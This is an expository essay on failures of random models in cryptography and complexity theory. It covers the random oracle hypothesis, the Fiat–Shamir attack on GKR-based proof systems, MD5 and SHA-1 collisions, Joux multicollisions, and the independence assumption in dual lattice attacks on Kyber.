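Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, had already tried to learn about real computation from random oracles. In the table, "efficient" means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input length.

| Class | Yes-or-no problems it contains |
|---|---|
| P | Those that an efficient program can solve |
| NP | Those for which every "yes" has a proof that an efficient program can check |
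| PSPACE | Those that a program can solve with memory limited to a fixed power of the input length, however long it takes |
| IP | Those for which an efficient program that tosses coins can verify every "yes" by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power, who may lie |

An oracle here is an infinite list of yes-or-no answers, one for each string of bits, and programs can look up any answer in one step. Charles Bennett and John Gill proved in 1981 that P and NP differ for almost every oracle, meaning with probability 1 when the answers are chosen at random. Like most results of this type, this matched what most theorists believed about the same classes without an oracle. A random list also has no structure that could distort the comparison. Bennett and Gill therefore proposed the random oracle hypothesis, that relations between complexity classes that hold for almost every oracle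 also hold without one.

The class IP provided the most striking counterexample. For problems in IP, a verifier can check a claim by questioning a prover instead of reading a written proof. Suppose the prover claims that two networks of n points are different, even after relabelling the points. The verifier secretly picks one network at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and will answer n questions correctly with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

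In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, extending work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) then proved that the two classes differ for almost every oracle, refuting the hypothesis. Earlier counterexamples used less natural classes.

Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the strings of length n. A PSPACE program can look up all 2ⁿ answers in turn, storing only whether the count so far is odd or even. An efficient verifier can look up only a few of them. For n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ strings, so a verifier that makes a million queries has less than a 10⁻²³ chance of looking up a typical string. Changing the oracle's answer to that string reverses the correct result, but the verifier behaves almost exactly as before, so it must be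 wrong for one of the two oracles. The prover can count all the answers but cannot convince the verifier of the total. Chang and colleagues show that, at each sufficiently large length, any given verifier is right for at most two thirds of the oracles. Over a series of widely spaced lengths, the chance that it is right every time falls to zero.

Unlike these random answers, each step of a real computation follows a simple rule that can be written as algebra. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes the product xy, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. A statement about a huge computation then becomes a statement about polynomials, which also have values at numbers other than 0 and 1. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable agree at most at d points, so a false statement will very probably fail a test at a random point from a large enough range. The verifier can do the final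 test because it has a formula for the computation. A polynomial can also pass through all the oracle's random answers, but finding its value at a new point generally requires all of those answers.

Algebra makes possible a kind of verification here that the random model rules out, whereas for the circle packings it ruled out numbers that the random model allowed. In this case, as with the hash functions, someone who has the code can do more than someone who can only ask for outputs. Having the code helps the attacker against a signature scheme and the honest verifier in IP.

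Chang and colleagues also found that the hypothesis depends on small details of a definition. In IP, the verifier must accept true statements with probability above 2/3 and false ones with probability below 1/3. They defined a variant, IPP, in which both thresholds are 1/2. Without an oracle, IP, IPP and PSPACE are all the same class. IPP also equals PSPACE relative to every oracle, so the hypothesis holds for IPP but fails for IP. They left open whether one can identify types of problem for which the hypothesis holds.

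### The dispute over contrived counterexamples

No sensible designer would add a rule that reveals the secret key. Canetti and colleagues called their schemes "unnatural" and made no claim about schemes already in the literature. Random oracle proofs also had a good record in practice. In *The random oracle model*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) looked back over two decades and argued that there was no evidence that a proof's reliance on a random oracle points to a weakness in the actual protocol. They also described several protocols whose designers, in trying to avoid random oracles, had introduced weaknesses that were not in the original versions.

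Their second point matters because designers have to choose between imperfect options. A proof without a random oracle makes a weaker assumption about the hash function, but it may require a more complicated protocol or a less suitable definition of security. That comparison favours random oracles as a design tool but does not explain why the last step of the recipe should work.

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi disagreed about what their theorem meant and published three separate conclusions. Canetti judged the random oracle a bad abstraction, partly because it breaks the link between a protocol and the hard problem it is based on. A security proof normally shows that anyone who breaks the protocol can also solve the hard problem. If the proof uses a random oracle, someone might break every real version of the protocol without getting any closer to solving that problem.

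Oded Goldreich, who also helped refute the random oracle hypothesis, accepted the random oracle model only as a sanity check. In his view, a scheme that is insecure with a random oracle should be rejected, but security with one is not evidence that the scheme is secure with a fixed function. He advised leaving security proofs in the model out of publications for the time being, because readers were likely to misunderstand them.

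Shai Halevi rejected pure luck as an explanation for the successes. He thought some of the schemes might be insecure in ways nobody had yet discovered, though this would become less likely with each year that passed. He also suggested that successful schemes might share some unidentified feature that makes the replacement safe. The feature would have to be subtle, because it must distinguish each ordinary scheme from a nearly identical one that contains the harmful rule. Meanwhile, he much preferred standards built on schemes with random oracle proofs to standards built on schemes without them.

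Halevi's position fits the evidence best. The proofs exclude a large class of attacks, and experience suggests that the remaining attacks are hard to find against ordinary schemes. But an insecure variant of a scheme can have an equally good proof, so the proof alone can't show that the original is secure with a fixed function. In practice, people also rely on the judgement that the scheme looks natural, and "natural" is no better defined than Bellare and Rogaway's "independent". Past experience is also a weaker guide here than it is for primes, because attackers look for exceptional cases.

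### Less contrived examples

Later work found failures that look less artificial. Jesper Buus Nielsen showed in 2002 that a whole task, and not just one odd scheme, can be possible with a random oracle and impossible without one. The task is non-committing encryption in a single message, which is useful against attackers who decide during a protocol whose computer to break into. Its security proof needs a simulator that first produces a ciphertext and later a secret key that decrypts it to any required message. With a real function and k-bit keys, one ciphertext can decrypt to at most 2ᵏ messages, far fewer than the 2²ᵏ possible messages of 2k bits. With a random oracle, the simulator can wait until it has the message and then choose an oracle answer that makes the ciphertext decrypt to it. It can't do this with a real function, whose outputs are all fixed from the start.

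Other results concern transformations, which are general methods for strengthening a scheme. Brzuska, Farshim and Mittelbach studied several in *Random-Oracle Uninstantiability from Indistinguishability Obfuscation*. One is the Fujisaki–Okamoto transform, a widely used method from the 1990s for protecting encryption against stronger attacks. Another, Encrypt-with-Hash, replaces the random choices in an encryption scheme with a hash of the message and the public key, so the same message always gives the same ciphertext.

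Their result assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs of similar size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell their scrambled versions apart. They build an encryption scheme that is secure by itself but includes a scrambled program in every ciphertext. The program reveals the message only if it is given code that reproduces the random choices used in the encryption. When those choices are truly random, such code almost certainly doesn't exist. After the transformation, the choices come from the hash function, whose code everyone has, so anyone can use the program to recover the message.

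The attack applies a natural transformation to an artificial encryption scheme. Brzuska and colleagues note that nobody knows whether Encrypt-with-Hash fails when applied to ElGamal, a standard scheme. They also found that one of the other transformations blocks the attack because it requires ciphertexts that look like random strings, and the output of known obfuscators does not look random. This requirement mattered more than the transformation's inventors had thought.

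Obfuscation can also help justify replacing a random oracle. Susan Hohenberger, Amit Sahai and Brent Waters used it to construct specific hash functions for full domain hash, a signature method that Bellare and Rogaway had justified with a random oracle. Replacing the oracle, previously an unproved step, is then provably safe for that method, provided that the obfuscation is secure and the user adopts one of these hash functions. Their result supports Halevi's suggestion that the replacement is safe for some identifiable classes of schemes.

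*Augmented Random Oracles* (Zhandry 2022) tries to repair the random oracle model, much as Granville repaired Cramér's model by adding the small primes. It keeps the random oracle and adds a second oracle that can query the first. The second oracle represents tools, such as obfuscation, that work on programs containing the hash function. Many of the schemes known as counterexamples are insecure in this model, so a proof in it gives some protection against attacks of the same kind. Fujisaki–Okamoto and Encrypt-with-Hash are secure in it if the transformations are modified or their ingredients meet stronger requirements. The model covers the ways of using a hash function's code that cryptographers have already thought of. Zhandry observes in slides on the work that the original model is still widely used despite the counterexamples.

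Incompressible encryption makes ciphertexts deliberately large, so that an attacker who discards even a small part of one learns nothing about the message, even after obtaining the secret key. Branco, Döttling and Dujmović, in *Rate-1 Incompressible Encryption from Standard Assumptions*, report a simple scheme that achieves this with a random oracle but is insecure with every real function. They used this result to justify designing their main scheme without a random oracle. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) calls the simple scheme natural, and itself attacks a standard proof system already in use.

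## The failure of Fiat–Shamir in a proof system in use

The proof system that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked lets one computer convince others that it ran a program correctly, so they don't have to rerun it. Its proofs depend on the Fiat–Shamir transform, a 1986 method that replaces a verifier's random questions with the output of a hash function.

### From random challenges to hashes

Interactive proofs are the conversations between verifier and prover that define the class IP. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) compares the verifier's random challenges to spot checks on homework. A student locks the answers to 100 problems in separate boxes, and the professor then picks ten at random to grade. If half the answers are wrong, the chance that all ten graded answers are right is about 1 in 1,700. The boxes must be locked before the professor picks,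 because a student who knew the ten problems in advance could pass by solving only those. Real protocols replace the boxes with a commitment, a short string that the prover computes from some data and that would no longer match if the data changed.

The conversation convinces only the person who chose the challenges, because onlookers can't tell whether the student and the professor agreed on the numbers in advance. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir therefore had the prover compute each challenge by hashing the conversation so far. The prover can then write out the whole conversation alone, and anyone can check it later by recomputing the hashes. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, rely heavily on such proofs because doing every computation on the blockchain would be too slow. Outside computers do much of the work and supply a proof of each result.

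A cheating prover who gets an unfavourable challenge can change the first message slightly and hash again. This would defeat the homework test, since a student with half the answers wrong would need only about 1,700 attempts to pass. The transform is therefore suitable only for protocols where a false claim has a negligible chance of passing. The blog post *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* gives the example of a protocol with 2²⁵⁶ possible challenges, only one of which lets a cheater succeed. After 2⁵⁰ attempts, the chance of hitting that challenge is 2⁻²⁰⁶.

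This calculation holds if the hash function is a random oracle, because each new attempt at cheating then gets a fresh random challenge, as it would from an honest verifier. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the transform is secure in this setting. For protocols with many rounds, the proof also requires that a cheater gains almost nothing by returning to an earlier round and trying a different message.

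Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, point out that the proof depends on fixing the interactive protocol before introducing the oracle. The computation that the prover makes claims about therefore has no access to the oracle. But a real hash function is a short program that another program can include.

### What Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov proved

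The system they attacked is built on the GKR protocol of Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. It handles computations written as arithmetic circuits, which consist of layers of additions and multiplications. The number of layers is the circuit's depth. A prover uses the system to show that it knows a secret input for which a given circuit produces a given output.

The prover commits to the secret input, and the verifier's challenges then reduce the claim about the output, layer by layer, to a quickly checked claim about the inputs. As in the proof that IP = PSPACE, a false claim about polynomials will almost certainly fail at a random point. The prover never has to commit to the intermediate results, which is one of the system's main advantages.

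Khovratovich and colleagues' first theorem is that, whichever hash function the transform uses, there is a circuit for which a cheater can produce an accepted proof of a false statement. Their second is that for any circuit and any output a cheater would like to prove, there is another circuit that always gives the same results as the original but lets the cheater prove that output even if it is false. Testing the replacement on every possible input would not reveal the problem. Any security guarantee would therefore have to depend on how a program is written as well as on what it computes.

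Both theorems require the system to accept circuits deep enough to evaluate the hash function and the commitment, with a few layers to spare. The second also requires room for the original computation. In the main versions of the attack, the cheater chooses the circuit after the hash function is known. Khovratovich and colleagues also describe versions whose circuit does not depend on the hash function, but these require either a much deeper circuit or further assumptions about the system's components.

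### Why the challenges stop being unpredictable

Suppose a prover picks a program, commits to an input and computes the resulting challenge. The prover would like to adjust the program so that a false claim passes at this challenge. But the program is part of what is hashed, so any adjustment changes the challenge, and the prover is no better off.

This obstacle disappears if the program can evaluate the hash function, because its results can then depend on the challenge while its text stays fixed. The usual estimate is that a false claim passes for only a tiny share of challenges, and it relies on the actual challenge being independent of which ones those are. The two are not independent when the same program influences both. This can happen even if the hash function has no flaw and nobody guesses its output. The interactive GKR protocol is still sound, because the verifier chooses the challenge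 at random after the program is fixed, so no program can compute it.

The idea goes back to the signature schemes of Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, which needed a contrived extra rule for messages that are programs. A general-purpose proof system needs no such rule because it normally checks programs that people submit. Fiat and Shamir originally turned particular identification schemes, based on problems in number theory, into digital signatures. Those schemes don't check arbitrary computations.

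### Polyhedra's patch and the limits of the attack

The work began in October 2024, when the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency ether, planned to offer a bounty for attacks on Fiat–Shamir proofs that use the popular hash function Poseidon. It asked Ron Rothblum, Guy's brother, to review the draft announcement. He replied that the wording was too loose, because cryptographers had long known of contrived protocols that fail with every hash function. According to Quanta Magazine, he was startled to learn that the foundation's cryptographers did not know this work.

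Before publishing in January 2025, Khovratovich and two colleagues warned Polyhedra, a company whose product Expander was a version of the system they had attacked. Polyhedra quickly released a patch based on their suggestion to make sure that the circuits are too weak to compute the hash function. Designers can do this by choosing a deeper hash function, or by having the prover commit to some intermediate results so that the circuits can be shallower. The researchers know of no attack on systems with this protection, but they say that whether such systems are secure is an open question.

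Searching a circuit for a copy of the hash function is not enough to rule out the attack, because the researchers show that a circuit general enough to run other programs can also be vulnerable, even if it was designed without any particular hash function in mind. The attack does not seem to work on simple fixed circuits. Systems in which the prover commits to every step of the computation lack the feature that made the attack possible, although that does not prove them safe.

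### Weak Fiat–Shamir

A much more common failure comes from an implementation mistake. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, distinguishes the proper transform from a "weak" one that hashes the prover's commitment but not the statement to be proved. The challenge then does not depend on the statement, so even with a perfect random oracle, a cheater can learn the challenge first and then choose a false statement to suit it.

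The security firm OtterSec found mistakes of this kind in six proof systems, including Expander. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) explains that the mistakes made it possible to prove false statements, such as that Fermat's last theorem has a counterexample. Developers had fixed all six systems by March 2026, usually with one or two lines of code.

OtterSec blames the way these systems are developed. Research papers usually describe the interactive protocol and leave programmers to decide what goes into the hash. When software has several modules, the programmers of each may assume that another module includes a particular value. Hashing also takes time, which puts pressure on programmers to leave values out. Ordinary tests do not reveal the problem because they run an honest prover.

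These errors are easy to correct once someone finds them, and they aren't evidence against the random oracle model, since a correct analysis in that model requires hashing the statement. The GKR attack, however, works on systems that apply the transform correctly.

### How much remains contrived

In the early 2000s, cryptographers had already designed protocols that were sound when run interactively but became unsound under Fiat–Shamir with every hash function. The usual reply was that these protocols were artificial. As Ran Canetti told Quanta Magazine, "nobody in their right mind would design a protocol this way".

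That reply no longer works for the protocol, because GKR was designed for ordinary purposes and had been widely studied. The program whose result the prover claims to know is still contrived. This is less reassuring in a general-purpose system, where the designer controls the protocol but other people supply the programs, and some of them may want to cheat.

Experts disagreed about the practical danger. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz called the result "fantastic" but thought people would be unlikely to choose a program containing the malicious part, because other programs would be more efficient. He was more worried about implementation errors. OtterSec's later findings support this concern, and one of the six faulty systems was Jolt, built by his own firm. Canetti considered the attack serious because programmers often rewrite code for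 different operating systems and complex code is hard to audit, so an attacker might slip in the malicious part unnoticed. Eylon Yogev of Bar-Ilan University believed criminals could easily use the attack to steal money.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier (2025) described the new cases as "slightly less weird (but still highly contrived)" and did not expect practical attacks to follow, but he thought the result ruled out any general proof of security for the transform. In *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir transformation (Pseudorandom Oracles based on Hash Functions)*, Gjøsteen (2025) suggested everything might be more or less fine if people choose their circuits independently of the hash function, though he was unsure, and he remarked sarcastically that the field is well known for its honesty. He also stressed that traditional uses of Fiat–Shamir are unaffected.

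Gjøsteen's condition seems to be the right one to check. It plausibly holds when a careful operator has chosen one simple program, but that is much harder to defend when strangers can submit their own. The second theorem makes it harder still, because tests of a program's outputs can't show whether someone wrote it with the hash function in mind.

### Repairs to the transform

Arnon and Yogev raise two objections to preventing the attack by making the hash function too complex for the circuits. First, the verifier also has to evaluate the hash function, so checking a proof could take more work than running the computation, which would defeat the purpose of the proof. Second, a hash function that is hard to compute in general may still be easy on the inputs that a cheater arranges.

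Their alternative makes the prover solve a puzzle before the challenge can be computed. The puzzle depends on the statement and the prover's first message. Solving it takes more steps than the circuit has, so the circuit can't solve it, but the verifier can check a solution quickly. Bitcoin mining puzzles would be unsuitable because a lucky guess can solve one at once.

Arnon and Yogev test the repair in a different random model, in which the circuit can also query the random oracle. The standard transform fails in this model, as it does in reality, while the repaired version is provably secure for a class of three-message protocols. The proof does not cover GKR, which has many more rounds and needs a short description of the circuit, because a circuit that contains a random oracle has no such description. The repair stops the known attack on GKR, but some contrived protocols are still insecure.

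Other protocols have a similar weakness. Many modern systems accept a program and convert it into the equations that they check. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, shows that if the first challenge comes from a hash of the program, a cheater who controls the program can prove false statements, provided that the conversion process is expressive enough. The affected systems include variants of Spartan and Aurora, two well-known proof systems. Hashing the equations instead removes this weakness. Fenzi proves that the system is then as sound as the corresponding one whose equations are not generated from a program, but this does not show that the Fiat–Shamir transform itself is safe.

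*On the Fiat–Shamir Security of Succinct Arguments from Functional Commitments* (Chiesa, Guan and colleagues, 2025) filled a gap in the older theory by proving that a popular way of building short proofs is secure with a random oracle. Such a proof helps rule out design errors, but the GKR-based system had the same kind of guarantee.

### Proofs without a random oracle

For some protocols, cryptographers can design a hash function that makes the transform provably sound. Jawale, Kalai and colleagues did this for GKR itself, assuming that learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations corrupted by small random errors, is extremely hard.

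Their result is consistent with the attack because the two concern different versions of GKR. Jawale and colleagues considered computations without a secret input. For a false claim in that version, few challenges have any acceptable response, so one can try to design a hash function that avoids them. The version that failed adds a commitment to a secret input, which makes it what cryptographers call an argument. In an argument, acceptable responses to a false claim may exist for every challenge, and security depends on how hard they are to find. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this difference crucial once a real hash function replaces the oracle.

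Fiat–Shamir can also be sound for some arguments. Guan and Yogev (2025), in *Micali's SNARG, Function Vector Commitments, and Fiat–Shamir*, studied Micali's short proofs, which Canetti and his co-authors had used in their signature counterexample. With some commitment schemes, Micali's method is unsound for every hash function. But Guan and Yogev prove that it is sound with a special commitment scheme and a matching hash function, at least for statements chosen before the hash function, so no attack can work for every choice of components. Their proof assumes that learning with errors is hard, and it also needs a commitment scheme that they can so far build only from strong assumptions.

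Deployed systems mostly use faster, general-purpose hash functions for which no such proof exists. Worldcoin's *Fiat-Shamir*, part of the documentation for a GKR-based system called Remainder, justifies using Poseidon by appealing to the random oracle model. By contrast, the computer-checked theorems in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) cover only the interactive protocol, with challenges drawn uniformly and independently, and the paper cites the attack as a reason to treat Fiat–Shamir separately.

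## False independence in hash functions and in estimates of attack cost

Cryptographers also use random models to estimate how many steps an attack on a system should take. These estimates multiply probabilities, so they presume that the events are independent. Wrongly presuming independence made two widely used hash functions look much stronger than they were. It also made attacks on a new encryption standard look more likely to succeed than the calculation justified.

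### The birthday bound

A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output. Every hash function has collisions, so its security depends on how hard they are to find. People usually sign a document's hash rather than the document itself. Someone who finds a harmless document and a harmful one with the same hash can have the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the harmful one.

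Suppose that a function with n-bit outputs behaves like a random one. Two given inputs then collide with probability 2⁻ⁿ. After q trials there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, so the expected number of collisions is about

q² / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

The expected number of collisions reaches 1 when q is about 1.4 · 2^(n/2), and the chance of at least one collision passes one half slightly earlier, at 1.18 · 2^(n/2). The estimate of about 2^(n/2) trials is called the birthday bound, because the same calculation shows why 23 people, who form 253 pairs, are more likely than not to include two with the same birthday.

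An attacker can find a collision by trying random inputs even if the hash function doesn't behave randomly. The chance that two random inputs have the same output is the sum of the squares of the output probabilities. This sum is smallest when all outputs are equally likely, so any unevenness helps the attacker. The birthday bound is therefore a reliable upper limit on the number of hash evaluations needed to find a collision in any hash function. Modeling the function as random also means assuming that no attack can do much better, and this assumption is false for some functions.

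### MD5 and SHA-1

MD5, designed in 1991, and SHA-1, published in 1995, were the most widely used hash functions for many years. Bellare and Rogaway used MD5 as their example of a function they expected to behave like a random one.

| Function | Output length | Birthday bound | Published cost of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 bits | 2⁶⁴ | about 2¹⁶ |
| SHA-1 | 160 bits | 2⁸⁰ | about 2⁶¹ |

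Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues presented the first collisions for MD5 in 2004. By 2009 Marc Stevens and others had reduced the number of evaluations needed to about 2¹⁶, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. Researchers at the Dutch institute CWI and at Google produced the first SHA-1 collision in 2017, using about 2⁶³ evaluations. Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin lowered the estimate to about 2⁶¹ in 2020. The random model thus overestimated the number of evaluations needed by a factor of about 500,000 for SHA-1 and 280 trillion for MD5.

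If a function is random, its output for one message gives no information about its output for another, however similar the messages are. MD5 and SHA-1 mix a message through dozens of simple steps, and a small difference between two messages passes through them in a partly predictable way. Wang's team found differences that cancel out by the end with a probability far above 2⁻¹²⁸. They also chose parts of the messages so that many of the early steps went as required, which left only the later steps to chance. The attack succeeds because it tries pairs of messages whose outputs are related, whereas in the birthday calculation every pair is equally likely to collide.

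### Joining two hash functions

A designer who doesn't fully trust either of two hash functions might concatenate their outputs. Two 128-bit functions then give a 256-bit output, for which the birthday bound is 2¹²⁸. This estimate seems sound even if neither function is perfect, since a collision must now occur in both at once.

In *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions. Application to Cascaded Constructions* (2004), Joux showed that about 2⁷⁰ work is enough if one of the two functions is iterated, as MD5 and SHA-1 are. An iterated hash function cuts the message into blocks and keeps a running value called the state. It combines each block with the current state to produce the next state, and it outputs the final state.

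1. Find two different first blocks that lead to the same state. If the state has 128 bits, this takes about 2⁶⁴ trials. Starting from that state, find two second blocks that again lead to a common state, and continue in this way for 64 blocks.
2. Choosing one block from each of the 64 pairs gives 2⁶⁴ different messages with the same output. Finding the pairs costs 64 · 2⁶⁴ = 2⁷⁰ trials.
3. By the birthday bound, 2⁶⁴ messages are enough to expect a collision in the other 128-bit function. The two colliding messages already agree in the first function, so they collide in both.

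The cause is the function's internal state, which is all it keeps of the blocks it has processed. Once two different blocks lead to the same state, every later step is identical for both if the same blocks follow, so each new collision doubles the number of messages that share an output. Finding four messages with a common output should take about 2⁹⁶ trials with a random function of the same output length, but it takes about 2⁶⁵ with an iterated function, because two successive collisions are enough.

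Joux's argument works even if a perfectly random function carries out each step of one hash function and the other hash function is a random oracle. The original estimate was right that two messages picked at random collide in both functions with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. It failed because an attacker can first collect a huge family of messages on which one function is constant, and then only has to find two of them that collide in the other.

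Don Coppersmith had used a similar idea in 1985 against one scheme. *Breaking the ICE* (2006), by Jonathan Hoch and Adi Shamir, extends Joux's result to functions that process the message several times in different orders, provided the repetition lengthens the message by at most a constant factor. Newer designs such as SHA-3 keep a state much longer than the output, which makes collisions between states far harder to find.

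### The dual attack on learning with errors

For an independence assumption that flattered the attacker, the best-studied case is the dual attack on learning with errors, the problem of noisy linear equations. Kyber, which the US standards agency NIST has adopted under the name ML-KEM, depends on a version of this problem. Its public data consist of a table of numbers A and a list

b = As + e,

where the secret s and the error e contain only small numbers. All arithmetic uses remainders on division by a fixed number q.

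The attacker looks for combinations of the equations in which the contribution from A almost cancels. Applying such a combination to b gives a fairly small number, whereas applying it to a random list would give each remainder with equal probability. The attacker can therefore score each combination by the cosine of 2π times the result divided by q. The score is 1 when the result is 0 and averages 0 when the result is random.

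A single score gives almost no information, so the attacker adds up N of them for each guess at part of the secret. Before scoring, the attacker removes the guessed part's contribution from b. What remains should look random if the guess is wrong, but the scores should have a small positive average ε if it is right. The attacker picks the guess with the highest total.

How large must N be? The right guess should score about Nε. For a wrong guess, each score has mean 0 and variance 1/2. If the scores are independent, the probability that their total reaches Nε is about e^(−Nε²). The right guess should therefore stand out among T guesses as long as

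ln T < Nε².

Many analyses of the attack used this condition, which assumes that the scores from different combinations are independent for any guess.

### What the attacks claimed

Guo and Johansson, in *Faster Dual Lattice Attacks for Solving LWE with applications to CRYSTALS* (2021), used a Fourier transform to score huge numbers of guesses at once. MATZOV, the Israel Defense Forces unit responsible for defensive information security, improved the method further in *Report on the Security of LWE* (2022). The table gives the estimated number of elementary operations in bits, where k bits means 2ᵏ operations. NIST's thresholds correspond to trying every 128-, 192- or 256-bit key of AES, a standard cipher.

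| Version | NIST threshold | Kyber's designers | Guo and Johansson | MATZOV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber512 | 143 | 151.5 | 147 | 137.5 |
| Kyber768 | 207 | 215.1 | 205 | 193.5 |
| Kyber1024 | 272 | 287.3 | 272 | 257.8 |

MATZOV's figures for all three versions are below the thresholds. About six bits of the reduction came from a lower estimate of the work needed to find the combinations, and this part does not depend on the independence assumption.

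Even 2¹³⁷ operations are far beyond any existing computer, so the dispute was about safety margins. MATZOV's *Improved Dual Lattice Attack* (2022), announced on NIST's public forum, first led to an argument about memory. The estimates count every memory access as one operation, however large the memory. Daniel Apon of the MITRE Corporation asked how a more realistic count would change the result, and the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein doubted that it would restore Kyber512's safety margin. He also pointed out that Kyber's own documentation had allowed for anything between 2¹³⁵·⁵ and 2¹⁶⁵·⁵ operations.

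### Wrong guesses that beat the right one

Léo Ducas and Ludo Pulles of CWI questioned the independence assumption itself in their 2023 paper *Does the Dual-Sieve Attack on Learning with Errors even Work?*, which translated the attack into geometry. A lattice is a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. Each guess corresponds to a target point in that space, and the right guess gives a target unusually close to the lattice. The short combinations are vectors of a related grid, the dual lattice, and a high total score indicates that the target is close.

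The easiest way to compare distances is to measure them against the radius of a ball with the same volume as one cell of the lattice, which we will call the standard distance. A random target is usually about this far from the nearest lattice point.

An earlier analysis by Thijs Laarhoven and Michael Walter used the independence assumption and implied that the scores could distinguish a random target from one placed up to 1.17 standard distances from a lattice point. Ducas and Pulles compared this with a theorem that Ducas had proved with Thomas Debris-Alazard, Nicolas Resch and Jean-Pierre Tillich. The theorem shows that, for random lattices, a target displaced by more than the standard distance has almost the same distribution as a random target, so no method can reliably tell which kind a single target is, even with unlimited computing power.

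This theorem does not cover the attacks on Kyber, in which the right target lies closer than the standard distance but is hidden among an enormous number of wrong ones. For these attacks, Ducas and Pulles used a volume argument. In n dimensions, a random target falls within r standard distances of the lattice with probability about rⁿ, so among 2.05ⁿ random targets, at least one should lie within 0.49 standard distances. In their asymptotic example, the right target lies at about 0.89 standard distances, so a wrong target should get the highest score. Under the independence assumption, however, the right target would score highest even among vastly more wrong ones.

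The same argument applies to the published parameters. Guo and Johansson's attack on Kyber512 compares about 2¹³⁴ guesses in 396 dimensions. By Ducas and Pulles's formulas, the closest wrong target should be at about 0.79 standard distances and the right one at about 0.84. MATZOV's parameters give nearly the same two distances.

A short proof gives the rule rⁿ for r below about one half. At the distances relevant to Kyber, the rule also depends on the heuristic that balls around different lattice points overlap very little. Experience supports this heuristic well. The wrong targets in a real attack are also not fully independent of one another. Ducas and Pulles therefore said they had invalidated the reasoning behind the claims but had not formally disproved the claims.

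In a smaller example with 100 dimensions, the usual method finds about 1.8 million short dual vectors. If their scores were independent, a random target would reach half the maximum total with probability below 10^(−100,000). The actual probability is at least around 10⁻⁵⁸, because a random target has about that chance of falling within about a quarter of the standard distance, and targets that close typically reach half the maximum.

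### What the score experiments showed

Ducas and Pulles then measured scores in 40 to 90 dimensions, testing 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) random targets for each dimension. Most of the distribution matched the prediction. The probability of a high score first fell as steeply as expected but then levelled off, so very high scores were far more common than the independence assumption predicted.

Scores for right guesses varied much more than predicted. In 90 dimensions, the average was within about 1% of the predicted value, but the standard deviation was 3,313 instead of 434. In 40 dimensions, the measured standard deviation was only 1.7 times the predicted one, so the discrepancy grew with dimension. The analysis had also predicted a symmetrical distribution, but the median was about a fifth below the average. A right guess was therefore more likely to score badly than the analysis had assumed.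 For the version of the attack that MATZOV used, the measured standard deviation was up to 340 times the stated upper limit.

The averages were right because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the terms are independent. Pintz pointed out the same problem in Cramér's model, which gives individual numbers the correct probabilities of being prime but gives the wrong spread for the total number of primes.

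For random targets even the variance is right, because any two scores from different directions are uncorrelated, but larger groups of scores can be dependent. If one dual vector is the sum of two others, and those two give results close to whole numbers, then the third does too. The product of the three scores averages 1/4 instead of 0. Ducas and Pulles showed that such a short relation visibly changes the distribution of the total, whereas a relation with larger coefficients, such as five times one vector plus seven times another, has little effect. The attack collects the shortest vectors it can find, so it gets many short relations. R250, the random-number generator that passed tests on pairs, had the same kind of three-way dependence.

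### Corrected analyses up to 2026

Ducas and Pulles (2026), in *Accurate Score Prediction for Dual-Sieve Attacks*, looked for a common cause of all these relations, since tracking them individually would be hopeless. They found one in the target's distance from the lattice. Moving a target closer shrinks all the relevant results together. They therefore fixed the distance before assuming independence, in line with Tao's rule. The new predictions closely matched experiments, including the excess of high scores, but are still heuristic. They left the true cost of the best dual attack to future work.

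Carrier, Meyer-Hilfiger and colleagues had meanwhile replaced one of the steps in MATZOV's attack with a decoding method. Their paper, *Assessing the Impact of a Variant of MATZOV's Dual Attack on Kyber*, first posted in 2022 and published in revised form in 2025, analyses the modified attack without the faulty assumption and supports the analysis with experiments. Their estimates for the three versions of Kyber are about 139.5, 195.1 and 259.7 bits, which are 3.5, 11.9 and 12.3 bits below NIST's thresholds and close to the figures MATZOV had claimed. In *PhD Defense Meyer Hilfiger*, Meyer-Hilfiger considers the controversy settled because a competitive dual attack can work as expected.

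Ducas was more cautious when Carrier (2025) announced the result on NIST's forum in *Selected Algorithm 2022 OFFICIAL COMMENT*. Ducas replied that the estimate undercounted one part of the work by 2.5 bits and left out a further overhead of about 5 bits for Kyber512. Adding both gives 147 bits, which is above the threshold. He also doubted that the arithmetic was precise enough for a Fourier transform on more than 2¹⁰⁰ numbers. The omitted overhead also affects the main rival method, and Ducas agreed that the two kinds of attack were now about equally good.

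Because the assumption was false, the argument for the 2022 figures was invalid, but this did not show that the figures were far off. With error-correcting codes, an attack of the same type had relied on the same assumption, and according to Ducas and Pulles, the corrected analysis increased the running time only by logarithmic factors. The effect of a false independence assumption has to be worked out case by case.

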